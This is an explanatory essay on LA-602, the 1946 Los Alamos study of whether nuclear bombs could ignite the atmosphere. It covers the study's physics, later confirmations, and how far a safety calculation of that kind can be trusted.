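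At a temperature of 10 MeV, for example, nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, or 6 per cent of the speed of light. With a reaction cross-section of 2 barns, each nucleus would react at a rate of about 150,000 per second, so it would last about 7 millionths of a second on average. The energy gain is then about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond. More generally, the gain in these units is 0.42 × √T, where T is the temperature in MeV, because the nuclei's average speed, and therefore how often they meet, increases with the square root of temperature.

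This formula ignores the electrical repulsion between the nuclei, so it treats slow nuclei, which would almost never touch, as if they reacted as readily as fast ones. The authors therefore repeated the calculation, keeping the 2-barn target only for collisions with enough energy to go over the Coulomb barrier, which they put at about 8.5 MeV. For weaker collisions, they reduced the target according to the chance that the nuclei would tunnel through the barrier.

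The physicist George Gamow had worked out this chance in the 1920s. In its simplest form, which treats the nuclei as points, it is proportional to:

**exp(−√(E_G / E))**

E is the energy of the collision, and E_G is a constant that depends on the masses and charges of the two nuclei. E_G is about 16,500 MeV for two nitrogen nuclei, so the chance drops steeply as the collision energy falls. At the temperature of the Sun's centre, the repulsion lowers the fusion rate of nitrogen by more than 150 orders of magnitude.

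According to Wiescher and Langanke, Gamow and Teller had used the same kind of average over a hot gas in 1938 to calculate how fast nuclei react inside stars. At very high temperatures the two versions of the calculation converge, because most collisions have enough energy to clear the barrier.

### Could hydrogen make it worse?

Air contains little hydrogen, but an explosion near the sea could raise clouds of steam, so the authors also considered reactions between nitrogen and the protons in steam. They found only two that released enough energy to matter, and one of those requires nitrogen-15, which makes up less than half of 1 per cent of natural nitrogen. A proton is also smaller than a nitrogen nucleus, so the target area for the collision would be about 1 barn, compared with 2 for two nitrogen nuclei. They concluded that protons could not add much to the energy they had already attributed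 to nitrogen.

The fragments of one fusion reaction might also hit fresh nitrogen nuclei before slowing down, and so cause further reactions directly. Here the authors did have some measurements. Experiments with neutrons and alpha particles had shown that nitrogen reacts strongly only at certain energies, and that even at those energies its target area is about an eighth of a barn, one-sixteenth of the value they had assumed for two nitrogen nuclei. However, the measurements covered only a limited range of energies, and for protons the authors had to argue by analogy with neutrons.

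### How fast would hot air radiate?

At these temperatures atoms come apart, and the air becomes a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. Whenever an electron passes close to a nucleus, the nucleus pulls it off course, and the electron gives off some of its energy as an X-ray or gamma ray. This radiation is bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". For electrons that move much more slowly than light, the loss follows a simple rule:

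**loss ∝ n_e × n_i × Z² × √T_e**

The quantities n_e and n_i are the numbers of electrons and nuclei in a given volume, Z is the charge of each nucleus, and T_e is the temperature of the electrons. Nitrogen's charge makes it a poor fuel. A nitrogen nucleus deflects electrons much more strongly than a hydrogen nucleus does, which multiplies the radiation by 7², and it comes with seven electrons instead of one. For the same number of nuclei at the same temperature, nitrogen therefore radiates 343 times as much as hydrogen.

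If the electrons were always as hot as the nuclei, the gain and the loss would both grow with the square root of the temperature, so their ratio would stay constant. With the 2-barn target and the rule for slow electrons, the loss would be roughly four times the gain at any temperature, which would almost complete the argument.

The electrons would be cooler than the nuclei. An alpha particle is more than 7,000 times as heavy as an electron, so it loses little energy when it hits one, just as a bowling ball hardly slows down when it hits a table-tennis ball. It transfers energy much more efficiently to other nuclei. The authors assumed that all the fusion energy went to the nuclei first and reached the electrons only through collisions with those nuclei.

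This assumption makes ignition look easier, because cooler electrons radiate less. It also requires separate temperatures for the nuclei and the electrons. For the electrons, the calculation uses the temperature at which they radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei. Electrons settle at this temperature because cooler ones warm up and hotter ones cool down.

In the simple case of slow electrons, this balance makes the temperature difference between the nuclei and the electrons proportional to the square of the electron temperature. When the nuclei are very hot, quadrupling their temperature only doubles that of the electrons. With the nuclei at 10 MeV, the electrons reach only around half an MeV.

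The gain depends on the temperature of the nuclei, and the loss depends on the temperature of the electrons, which lags further behind as the air gets hotter. The gain therefore rises faster than the loss. But at half an MeV, electrons move at close to the speed of light and radiate more than the simple rule predicts. The calculation includes this correction, which keeps the loss above the gain.

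### The safety factor

LA-602 expresses the result as a safety factor:

**safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain**

If the ratio of energy loss to energy gain were below 1, hot air would heat itself further and the reaction could spread. Above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" plots two versions of the gain, along with the loss from bremsstrahlung, against temperature. The loss is greater than either version of the gain at every temperature plotted, so on these assumptions air has no ignition temperature.

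The curves do approach each other as the temperature rises, however. The safety factor falls steeply from the thousands at the lower temperatures on the graph to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* calls this the "only disquieting feature" of the results. The factor of 60 that Hawkins gives in the official history is for a lower temperature, 3 MeV, so it doesn't describe the worst case.

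A temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion kelvin. Wiescher and Langanke write that nuclear explosions heat the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, where the safety factor is too large to have any practical meaning. The safety factor of 1.6 therefore applies to air far hotter than any bomb has made it.

A safety factor of 1.6 means that the air loses energy 60 per cent faster than it gains it. The factor is not the probability of ignition, though it is easy to misread as one. Bethe insisted on this distinction thirty years later, in reply to Dudley's article about the danger. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities", he wrote in a letter quoted by Inside Science; "it is simply impossible." Probability applies only to whether the numbers and reasoning behind the calculation were right.

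At 10 MeV the margin for error was small. The safety factor would have dropped to 1 if the true gain had been 60 per cent higher than assumed, or the true loss 38 per cent lower. The case for safety at that temperature therefore depends heavily on whether the calculation really overestimated the danger. The table lists the main choices made in the calculation.

| Uncertain point | Assumption in LA-602 | Why it exaggerates the danger |
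|---|---|---|
| Energy from each reaction | 17.7 MeV every time | Many reactions would have other products and release less |
| Chance that nuclei react when they touch | Every contact is a reaction, with a target of 2 barns | Some nuclei would separate again without fusing |
| Repulsion between nuclei | None, in one version of the calculation | Slow nuclei almost never touch |
| Where the energy goes | It stays where fusion releases it | Fast fragments would carry some of it away |
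| Which particles it heats | Nuclei first, electrons only afterwards | Electrons would take some of it directly and radiate it |

These choices all move the result in the same direction, so their errors add up. The most important is probably the 2-barn target, because the gain is proportional to it. If only half of all contacts led to fusion, the lowest safety factor would be 3.2 instead of 1.6. Later measurements found a target smaller than the assumed 2 barns.

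"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" excluded the reaction that produces silicon, even though it releases the most energy. If every collision produced silicon and all 27 MeV stayed in the air, the gain would rise by about half, and the lowest safety factor would fall to about 1.05. Even this impossible case would not quite ignite the air, but it would leave almost no margin. The paper's physical reasons for excluding the reaction are strong, but its bound still required some judgement about which dangers were realistic enough to include.

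### How large a bomb would it take?

A second argument against ignition at 10 MeV was that a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature to start a reaction that could spread. In a small volume, the fast fragments from fusion would escape into the cold air before sharing their energy with the hot nuclei. The heated region would therefore have to be at least about as wide as the distance these fragments travel.

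The most energetic fragments are alpha particles, and LA-602 puts this distance at 57 metres. In ordinary air, an alpha particle stops within a fraction of a metre because it loses its energy to slow-moving electrons. In air at 10 MeV, the electrons already move much faster than the alpha particle and take far less energy from it, so it travels farther.

The energy needed to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius can be worked out in four steps:

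1. The sphere has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres. It contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons.
2. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the average nucleus has an energy of 15 MeV, because the average energy of a particle in a hot gas is one and a half times the temperature. The nuclei therefore need about 6 × 10³² MeV.
3. The electrons are at around half an MeV. They move so fast that the rule of one and a half no longer holds, and they have about 1 MeV each. This adds about 3 × 10³² MeV.
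4. The total is about 9 × 10³² MeV. Fission releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV per kilogram, so the bomb would have to fission about 1.8 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

The Trinity bomb fissioned roughly 1 kilogram of material. Even if all of its energy had gone into heating this one sphere of air, it would have fallen short by a factor of nearly two million. The required energy is equivalent to about 34,000 megatons of TNT. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961, released 50 megatons.

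LA-602 arrives at a mass of the same order but adds that the real requirement is much greater, because most of the energy inside a fission bomb turns into radiation. It estimates that at most 1 per cent would be available to heat the air to such a temperature. On that estimate, the bomb would have to fission about 180 million kilograms, nearly 200 million times as much as Trinity did.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" expressed more concern about the Super, the fusion weapon that had prompted Teller's original question. Deuterium nuclei have only one unit of charge, so burning deuterium radiates much less than a fission bomb, and more of its energy could reach the surrounding nuclei directly. The Super might therefore be more dangerous, kilogram for kilogram. But heating the sphere would still take more than 400 tonnes of deuterium, even with no losses, because deuterium that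 burns completely releases only about four times as much energy as the same mass of fissioned plutonium.

They also considered a smaller sphere. In the reaction that Bethe remembered from 1942, nitrogen nuclei turn into carbon and oxygen. These fragments have larger charges than alpha particles and would stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of about 7 metres would be large enough to hold them. It has about one five-hundredth of the volume of the sphere in the main calculation, so a bomb that put all its energy into the air would need to fission only about 3,300 kilograms. However, the carbon and oxygen reaction releases much less energy than the 17.7 MeV in the main calculation, so the safety factor is higher, and the smaller sphere would cool more quickly.

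The abstract refers to bombs with a volume "greater than 1000 cubic meters". This is the volume of the bomb itself, whereas the 776,000 cubic metres of the larger sphere is a volume of heated air. At the density of uranium, 180 million kilograms would fill about 9,500 cubic metres, and 400 tonnes of liquid deuterium would fill about 2,500, so both are consistent with the abstract. The abstract's figure could be mistaken for the volume of the smaller sphere of air, which happens to be about 1,400 cubic metres.

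### Why a larger fireball loses more

Nobody in 1946 could be sure how large bombs would eventually become, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers what would happen if a bomb heated a large enough sphere of air to 10 MeV. The answer depends on what happens to the radiation as it escapes the sphere.

X-rays and gamma rays escape a small fireball without hitting anything, but in a larger one many of them hit an electron first. When radiation hits a slow electron, it gives up some of its energy. This is called Compton scattering, after its discoverer, Arthur Compton. In a very hot gas, the electron usually passes energy to the radiation instead, which is called inverse Compton scattering. As the electrons cool, they draw more energy from the nuclei, removing the heat that fusion needs.

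The density of electrons in air sets the distance at which this becomes important. Radiation travels about 40 metres on average before it meets an electron, if one uses the standard value for low-energy radiation. In a sphere 57 metres in radius, a typical ray would therefore have about one such collision before it got out. Each collision can transfer a lot of energy. For soft radiation and fairly slow electrons, the average gain, as a fraction of the energy the ray already has, is:

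**gain per collision ≈ 4 × T_e / (m_e c²)**

The energy equivalent of an electron's mass, m_e c², is about 0.51 MeV, so for electrons at half an MeV the formula gives a gain of about 400 per cent. The formula is no longer accurate at such high energies, and it overstates the effect for radiation that is already energetic. It still shows that the extra loss cannot be small. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that in the hottest air it considers, inverse Compton scattering could remove several times as much energy as bremsstrahlung alone. The true safety factor at 10 MeV would then be well above 1.6.

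The effect also grows as the reaction spreads, because a wider region of hot air holds its radiation for longer and each ray collides with more electrons before it escapes. The authors treated the edge of a large fireball as a flat wave of fusion in the air, and calculated that inverse Compton scattering would become important after the wave travelled about 100 metres. The atmosphere is many kilometres deep, so the reaction would die out long before it spread through any substantial part of it.

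Both small and large fireballs therefore lose energy in ways that work against ignition. The fast fragments that would keep a small fireball hot escape from it. A large fireball retains these fragments, but its electrons lose energy to the radiation passing through it.

Wiescher and Langanke, by contrast, interpret the abstract as saying that the potential danger remains for much more powerful fission bombs and for fusion bombs. They quote its statement that only bombs greatly exceeding those "now under consideration" could reach such temperatures. But they omit the next sentence, which Inside Science does quote, and which states that even with bombs of that size, Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible. According to the abstract, then, larger bombs would remove one safeguard, but another would take its place.

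### What the authors left open

The final page of LA-602 is more guarded than the abstract. The argument about Compton scattering assumes that the reaction moves outward as a simple flat wave. LA-602 expresses confidence that such a wave would go out, even if some of the paper's numbers were wrong. But it acknowledges a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself in the atmosphere. It does not describe that mode or offer a calculation to rule it out.

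They also pointed out that a reaction would not have to spread without limit to be a disaster. Even if it stopped within a few hundred metres, the ground shock and radioactive contamination might be catastrophic for the whole world. Fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres of a bomb would release as much energy as 1.5 million megatons of TNT, about 80 million times the yield of Trinity. A reaction that was dying out would consume only part of that nitrogen, but even one-thousandth of it would release as much energy as 30 Tsar Bombas. Compton scattering would come too late to prevent this damage, because it takes full effect only after the fireball has grown. The main safeguard was therefore the safety factor, which indicates that the reaction could not sustain itself in the first place.

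"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concludes that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, which is weaker than the word "impossible" in its abstract. It considers unlimited spread even less likely, and gives two reasons for caution. The argument was complex, with the electron temperature, the size of the sphere and the Compton loss all depending on earlier estimates, and it lacked satisfactory experimental support. An earlier passage recommends one remedy, measuring how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, while expressing doubt that any bomb could make air hot enough for the answer to matter.

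## Has later work confirmed the answer?

Later checks have supported LA-602's conclusion, and most have shown a wider margin of safety. Earth has survived more than two thousand nuclear tests, which is the best-known evidence for the conclusion but also some of the weakest.

### The Oak Ridge measurements

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed a reaction cross section of 2 barns for two nitrogen nuclei because nobody had measured it. The question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere became more pressing in January 1950, when President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. According to Wiescher and Langanke, scientists also considered fusion between oxygen nuclei in sea water. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei of this size fuse.

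According to Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that housed the experiment, Alexander Zucker arrived in August 1950 with a new doctorate, and by November he and a colleague could produce nitrogen atoms stripped of three electrons. He then built a 63-inch cyclotron, which accelerates charged particles in a widening spiral, inside magnets that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. He and Harry Reynolds used it to measure the nitrogen reaction and concluded that the reaction was too rare to make atmospheric ignition a credible threat.

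According to Y-12's account, Zucker knew he was working on the ignition problem, but Wiescher and Langanke report that Zucker recalled otherwise. He said that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. If he was right, the secrecy may have helped, because experimenters who don't know which answer people hope for have less reason to favor it. It is also unclear whether the result came in time to influence the hydrogen bomb, since the papers appeared in 1953 and the United States had tested its first hydrogen bomb, Ivy Mike, in 1952.

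The published data are less direct than these accounts suggest. In *Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*, Reynolds, Scott and Zucker (1953) describe bombarding various targets with nitrogen and using a Geiger counter to identify the radioactive products by their half-lives. Their nitrogen target also contained carbon and oxygen impurities. They give yields only relative to the rate at which a carbon target produced sodium-24. The nitrogen target produced nitrogen-13 at 0.2 times that rate and oxygen-15 at 0.4 times that rate. These ratios alone do not give a cross section in barns.

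The method also could not detect the reactions that mattered most in LA-602. When two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and helium, or carbon and oxygen, the products are stable, so a Geiger counter does not register them. The nitrogen-13 came from collisions in which a neutron passed from one nucleus to the other, a reaction that releases almost no energy.

The beam covered only part of the relevant range of energies. Its energy averaged 19 MeV and reached 30 MeV, but when a moving nucleus hits a stationary one of the same mass, only half of that energy is available for the reaction. The collision energy therefore averaged 9.5 MeV, just above the Coulomb barrier, and reached at most 15 MeV, which is the average collision energy in air at a temperature of 10 MeV.

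Wiescher and Langanke nevertheless conclude from the measurements by Zucker and others that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 assumed, though they do not give a cross section in barns. *Don't Fear the Strangelet* says that no measurement exists for nitrogen at these extreme temperatures, but it takes a rough value from a 1979 study of nuclei of similar size, which found cross sections peaking near 1 barn. A cross section of that size would double LA-602's lowest safety factor.

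The exact size of the target hardly matters in a real fireball. Wiescher and Langanke put the energies of the nuclei at a few hundred thousand electronvolts, which is too low for nearly all of them to overcome the Coulomb barrier and touch.

They also identify a reaction that LA-602 left out. A fission bomb releases many neutrons, some of which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction cannot spread, because each one uses up a neutron and releases a proton in its place. But by the 1960s, nuclear testing had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the Earth's atmosphere.

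### Dudley's challenge

H. C. Dudley reopened the question in November 1975 with "The Ultimate Catastrophe", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the atmosphere and wanted somebody to repeat the calculations on a modern computer.

Other physicists were scornful. Frank von Hippel replied in January 1976 with a letter headed "Taxes Credulity", and Bethe answered later that year that ignition was impossible.

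Dudley's request for a new calculation was reasonable even if the danger was imaginary, because LA-602 was almost thirty years old and had called for further work. The exchange added no evidence about nitrogen, but it seems to have prompted the calculation Dudley wanted.

### What a burning planet would need

Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, published that calculation in 1979 as *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. Wood was a protégé of Teller, who had co-written LA-602, so the study was not wholly independent of the earlier work. However, it examined more generally what an atmosphere or ocean would have to be like for a nuclear detonation to travel through it indefinitely.

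A detonation wave is a shock that heats and compresses the material in front of it until the material reacts, and the energy from the reaction drives the shock onward. Weaver and Wood divided such waves into two classes:

- **Matter and radiation at similar temperatures.** This happens when radiation cannot easily escape. Fusion then has to supply enough energy to heat both the next layer of material and the radiation inside it.
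- **Matter much hotter than the radiation.** This happens when radiation escapes or has no time to build up. Fusion then has to supply energy faster than the electrons radiate it away.

LA-602 examined the hot-matter case in detail but trapped radiation only briefly. Weaver and Wood worked out the conditions for both, and included chain reactions in which the fast products of one fusion directly cause the next. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a detonation wave "under any circumstances". This conclusion is stronger than LA-602's and does not depend on the size of the bomb, because a wave that cannot sustain itself will die out however powerfully it starts. It also helps rule out the "less simple mode of burning" that LA-602 had left open, although Weaver and Wood still treated the atmosphere as a flat layer.

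Weaver and Wood then calculated that an explosion of about 2 × 10⁷ megatons could ignite the ocean if one in 300 of its hydrogen nuclei were deuterium. The real proportion is about one in 6,000, a twentieth of that. They called the energy required "fantastic". It equals the yield of 400,000 Tsar Bombas, and a bomb would have to burn about 250,000 tonnes of deuterium completely to release it.

The proportion of deuterium matters so much because it limits how hot fusion could make the water. As a rough estimate, if all the deuterium in a cubic metre of sea water fused and none of the energy escaped, the water would reach about 1.4 million kelvin. With twenty times as much deuterium, it would reach about 19 million kelvin, and at that temperature each deuterium nucleus would be hundreds of millions of times more likely to fuse with any given neighbour.

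The imaginary ocean makes the result for the real one more convincing, because it shows that the method can also find that an ocean would ignite. It also shows that the real ocean is safe partly because of its composition, and that no law of physics rules out a planet with a sea that a large enough explosion could ignite.

### The 2026 re-derivation

In July 2026 a writer using the name djbinder worked through LA-602 in an appendix to *Don't Fear the Strangelet*. The appendix starts with the simple case in which the electrons are as hot as the nuclei, then applies LA-602's corrections for cooler electrons, electrons moving at close to the speed of light, and the Coulomb barrier.

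With these corrections, the safety factor falls to a minimum at an intermediate temperature and then rises again. This matters because the graph in LA-602 shows the gain and the loss getting closer as the temperature rises, so a reader might fear that they would eventually cross.

Djbinder, who had help from the AI model Claude, also found a mistake in LA-602. LA-602 gives a correct formula for the electron temperature, but it plots a curve that does not match the formula and uses that curve to calculate the safety factor. With the formula, the lowest safety factor is higher than 1.6. Djbinder could not explain the discrepancy.

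A pseudonymous blog post has less authority than a reviewed paper, but anybody who knows the physics can check this claim against LA-602. If the claim is right, the mistake was not one of LA-602's deliberate exaggerations. It happened to make the air look more dangerous, but it could as easily have made the air look safer.

The appendix recalculates the safety factor under three assumptions about how readily nitrogen fuses, using two estimates of the radiation for each. The air loses energy faster than it gains it in all six cases, and the more realistic assumptions give larger margins. One of the radiation estimates comes from a 1995 analysis by Todd Rider, which also compares possible fuels for fusion power. In that analysis, the only fuels that might ignite contain deuterium. All the others radiate energy faster than they produce it, even at their best temperature, if the nuclei and electrons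 are in thermal equilibrium. People who design fusion reactors would welcome another fuel that ignites, so they have no motive to exaggerate the losses.

The appendix also works out how little fusion would occur if the air trapped its radiation and so could get no hotter than about 17 million kelvin. At that temperature, the repulsion between nuclei reduces the fusion rate by a factor of roughly:

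**exp(−3 × (E_G / 4T)^(1/3))**

E_G is the constant for two nitrogen nuclei, about 16,500 MeV, and T is the temperature, about 0.0014 MeV. The expression comes to about exp(−427), or 10⁻¹⁸⁵. It treats the nuclei as points, and allowing for their real size raises the result by about twenty powers of ten. Even with that increase, if the whole atmosphere stayed at that temperature for the age of the universe, the expected number of fusions between nitrogen nuclei would be far below one.

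Denser air would be no closer to ignition as long as its radiation could escape, because the energy gained from fusion and the energy lost to bremsstrahlung both increase with the square of the density. Wiescher, however, told Advanced Science News that the atmosphere's density is too low for any bomb to ignite it. He added that air a hundred times denser would still be thinner than water, and that underwater tests had not ignited the sea.

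Low density makes it harder to heat a large enough region of air. In air a hundred times denser, the fragments from fusion would stop in a hundredth of the distance, and the 57-metre sphere in LA-602 would shrink to about half a metre. Heating it would take a ten-thousandth of the energy, or about 3.4 megatons instead of 34,000. The limited size of bombs would then offer much less protection, and safety would depend mainly on the energy balance.

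### What survival proves

None of the more than two thousand nuclear explosions so far has ignited the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke regard the Tsar Bomba of 1961 as experimental confirmation that even a 50-megaton bomb does not create the conditions for ignition. The tests are good evidence about bombs like those already built, but they did not check LA-602's calculation at 10 MeV, where its margin was smallest.

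The record is also weaker statistical evidence than it looks. If every test had the same chance, p, of igniting the atmosphere, the chance of surviving 2,000 tests would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 670. By the usual statistical standard, survival rules out only risks larger than that. If the risk had been three in a million per test, the figure in Buck's interview with Compton, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would have been 99.4 per cent.

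Even the bound of 1 in 670 assumes that somebody could have observed either outcome. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark explained this problem in *Nature* in 2005, when they discussed whether an accelerator or a natural event could destroy the Earth. If a thousand planets each carried out 2,000 tests with a risk of 1 in 670 per test, about fifty would survive. Everyone left to look back would see a perfect safety record, just as they would if ignition were impossible, so the record does not help to tell the two cases apart.

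Some philosophers think that survival is still some evidence that testing is safe. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and they all miss. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, people are more likely to be alive after 2,000 tests if testing is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether observers may treat their own existence as evidence or must take it for granted from the start. Even if Leslie is right, the record supports nothing stronger than the bound of 1 in 670.

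Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem for natural catastrophes. If such events often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. They used the Earth's relatively late formation to calculate that such events destroy a planet like Earth at most about once in a billion years. The bound also applies to accelerators because cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally.

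It does not apply in the same way to nuclear tests, because no common natural event heats air as a bomb does. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released about 120 million megatons, six times the energy in Weaver and Wood's imaginary ocean, but it spread that energy through a much larger mass at a far lower temperature.

Observer selection does not weaken evidence from experiments that people would have survived whatever the result. Reynolds and Zucker could have found that nitrogen fused more readily than LA-602 assumed, and they would have survived to report it. People could also have survived a reaction that burned some of the air and then died out, and they would have measured more energy than the bomb itself could supply.

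## How much could the answer be trusted before the test?

The physicists were right that the Trinity bomb would not ignite the air, but that doesn't prove their argument was strong. Much of the best evidence came later. Before the test in July 1945, nobody had exploded a nuclear bomb, measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, or worked out what conditions would let a nuclear detonation spread through an atmosphere. The physicists had Bethe's estimate from 1942 and Konopinski's wartime calculations, of which at most a summary survives.

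Popular accounts often put a number on the danger that remained: three chances in a million.

### Where "three in a million" comes from

The three-in-one-million figure comes from Pearl Buck's interview with Arthur Compton, which *The American Weekly* published in 1959. In the passage that Inside Science reprints, Buck writes that Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth at "more than approximately three in one million". She adds that calculation "proved the figures slightly less" and that the project continued. Both statements are her paraphrase, not quotations from Compton.

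Three in a million was therefore Compton's threshold for stopping. Buck gave no exact figure for the calculated chance. When Dudley revived the subject in 1975, he presented "slightly less than three parts in a million" as the probability of ignition.

The press has since changed the number as well. Scientific American and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give the odds as slightly less than "one in three million", which is nine times smaller than the original three in a million (about one in 333,000). Both also say that Compton calculated the odds himself, although Bethe recalled that Compton never saw the calculations.

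There are good reasons to doubt that anybody computed such a probability. Bethe denied it outright in his reply to Dudley, and LA-602 and the official history both give a safety margin instead. Turning that margin into a probability would have required estimating how likely each number was to be wrong, and by how much. No known document from the project contains such an estimate. The result also came out just below the level at which Compton would have stopped, which is suspiciously convenient.

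However, Teller also spoke of "one in a million", and Hamming remembered a colleague asking him to check a probability, so people at Los Alamos may well have talked about the danger as a probability. If somebody did give Compton a figure, it was probably a way of expressing great confidence rather than the result of a calculation.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a properly calculated probability would not have been the whole risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The argument may have a flaw, and the catastrophe may then be much more likely. They write the full probability as:

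**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

X means the catastrophe happens, and A means the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(not A) is the probability that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X | not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if it has one.

As an illustration with invented inputs, suppose that a report in 1945 had put the chance of ignition at 3 in a million. Suppose also that such a report had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that ignition would have had a 1 in 100 chance if it did:

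1. The sound argument contributes 0.000003 × 0.999, or about 3 in a million.
2. The possible flaw contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million.
3. The total is about 13 in a million, more than four times the reported figure.

More than three-quarters of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had given one in three million instead, the total would still have been above 10 in a million. Accepting Bethe's claim that ignition was "simply impossible" would have lowered the total only to 10 in a million, because the argument for it could also be wrong.

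The result depends heavily on the invented inputs. If the chance of ignition given a flaw were 1 in 10,000, the total would be 3.1 in a million. If instead the chance of a flaw were 1 in 100, with the other inputs unchanged, the total would be 103 in a million.

Ord and colleagues look for evidence of how often arguments fail. One study of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Retractions are an imperfect measure of error because they include fraud and miss many serious mistakes. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though a mistake can kill. From such figures, Ord and colleagues suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

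Small chances of error add up in a long argument. A study of strangelets that helped to justify the RHIC collider needed about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error, far larger than the study's reported risk of one in 500 million a year.

The probability of disaster given a flaw is harder to estimate, because a wrong argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, correcting the mistake that djbinder found in LA-602 made the air look safer. A flaw matters only if it hides a real danger, and the frequency of mistakes in published papers doesn't measure how often that happens.

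When a report gives a chance of one in a billion, a flaw in it could mean that the true risk is much higher, but only very slightly lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems equally likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply would not have helped the Manhattan Project, because Teller had suggested a specific way the bomb could ignite the air.

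*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider. At an Oxford conference, Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a major study of the collider's safety, cited disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the safety argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a billion chance of disaster, the probability of disaster would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times the stated figure. So 10⁻⁴⁰ can only be the probability of disaster if the safety argument is right.

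Any argument could be wrong, but a second, independent argument can reduce the danger. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. The physicists seem to have had two arguments before Trinity, at least if the official history dates its summary correctly. The first was that a bomb was far too cool for nitrogen nuclei to overcome their repulsion. The second was that even at much higher temperatures, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Because the first relied on the bomb's temperature and the second on radiation, a mistake about either would have undermined only one argument. But both depended on the physicists having thought of every important process.

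The number of people who checked the work also matters. Ord and colleagues consider independent repetition the most effective way to remove errors, and they warn that people who want a particular answer tend to find it. Secrecy kept the ignition problem within a small group whose project depended on a reassuring answer. But Teller had raised the concern himself, and Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work, so some members were willing to disagree.

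### Three ways for a safety calculation to fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations. The calculations can contain mistakes, such as the mix-up between imperial and metric units that destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999. A safety calculation can also fail in three ways even when its arithmetic is correct.

The first kind of uncertainty is when physicists know that a process occurs but have not measured how strong it is. In LA-602, this was the reaction rate of nitrogen nuclei, for which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used a conservative bound.

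An omitted mechanism is a process that known physics allows but that the calculation leaves out. A conservative bound does not protect against this, because physicists can exaggerate only the effects they include. For example, neutrons can carry a chain reaction through cold uranium. A physicist who did not know this could compare the heating and cooling of a lump of uranium, exaggerate every known source of heat, and still wrongly conclude that the lump was safe.

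Finally, the calculation may depend on an unknown law of nature. Ord and colleagues give the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the flow of heat through the ground to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. The accepted age is now about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times his upper estimate. Kelvin could not have avoided this mistake by choosing more cautious values for the quantities he knew.

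Hawkins took the possibility of unknown physics seriously in the official history. He argued that the calculation depended mainly on the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which physicists understood very well, and that the stability of matter in the universe also counted against a catastrophe. But he admitted that physicists knew almost nothing about what powered exploding stars. Percy Bridgman, who objected to the 1946 underwater test, put more weight on this kind of ignorance. He doubted that even the best minds could imagine everything that might happen in entirely new conditions.

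### Castle Bravo

In 1954 some of the world's leading weapons scientists greatly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel. The designers at Los Alamos predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive. The bomb was detonated on 1 March at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, and released 15 megatons, which is still the largest yield of any American test. It left a crater nearly two kilometres wide in the atoll's reef.

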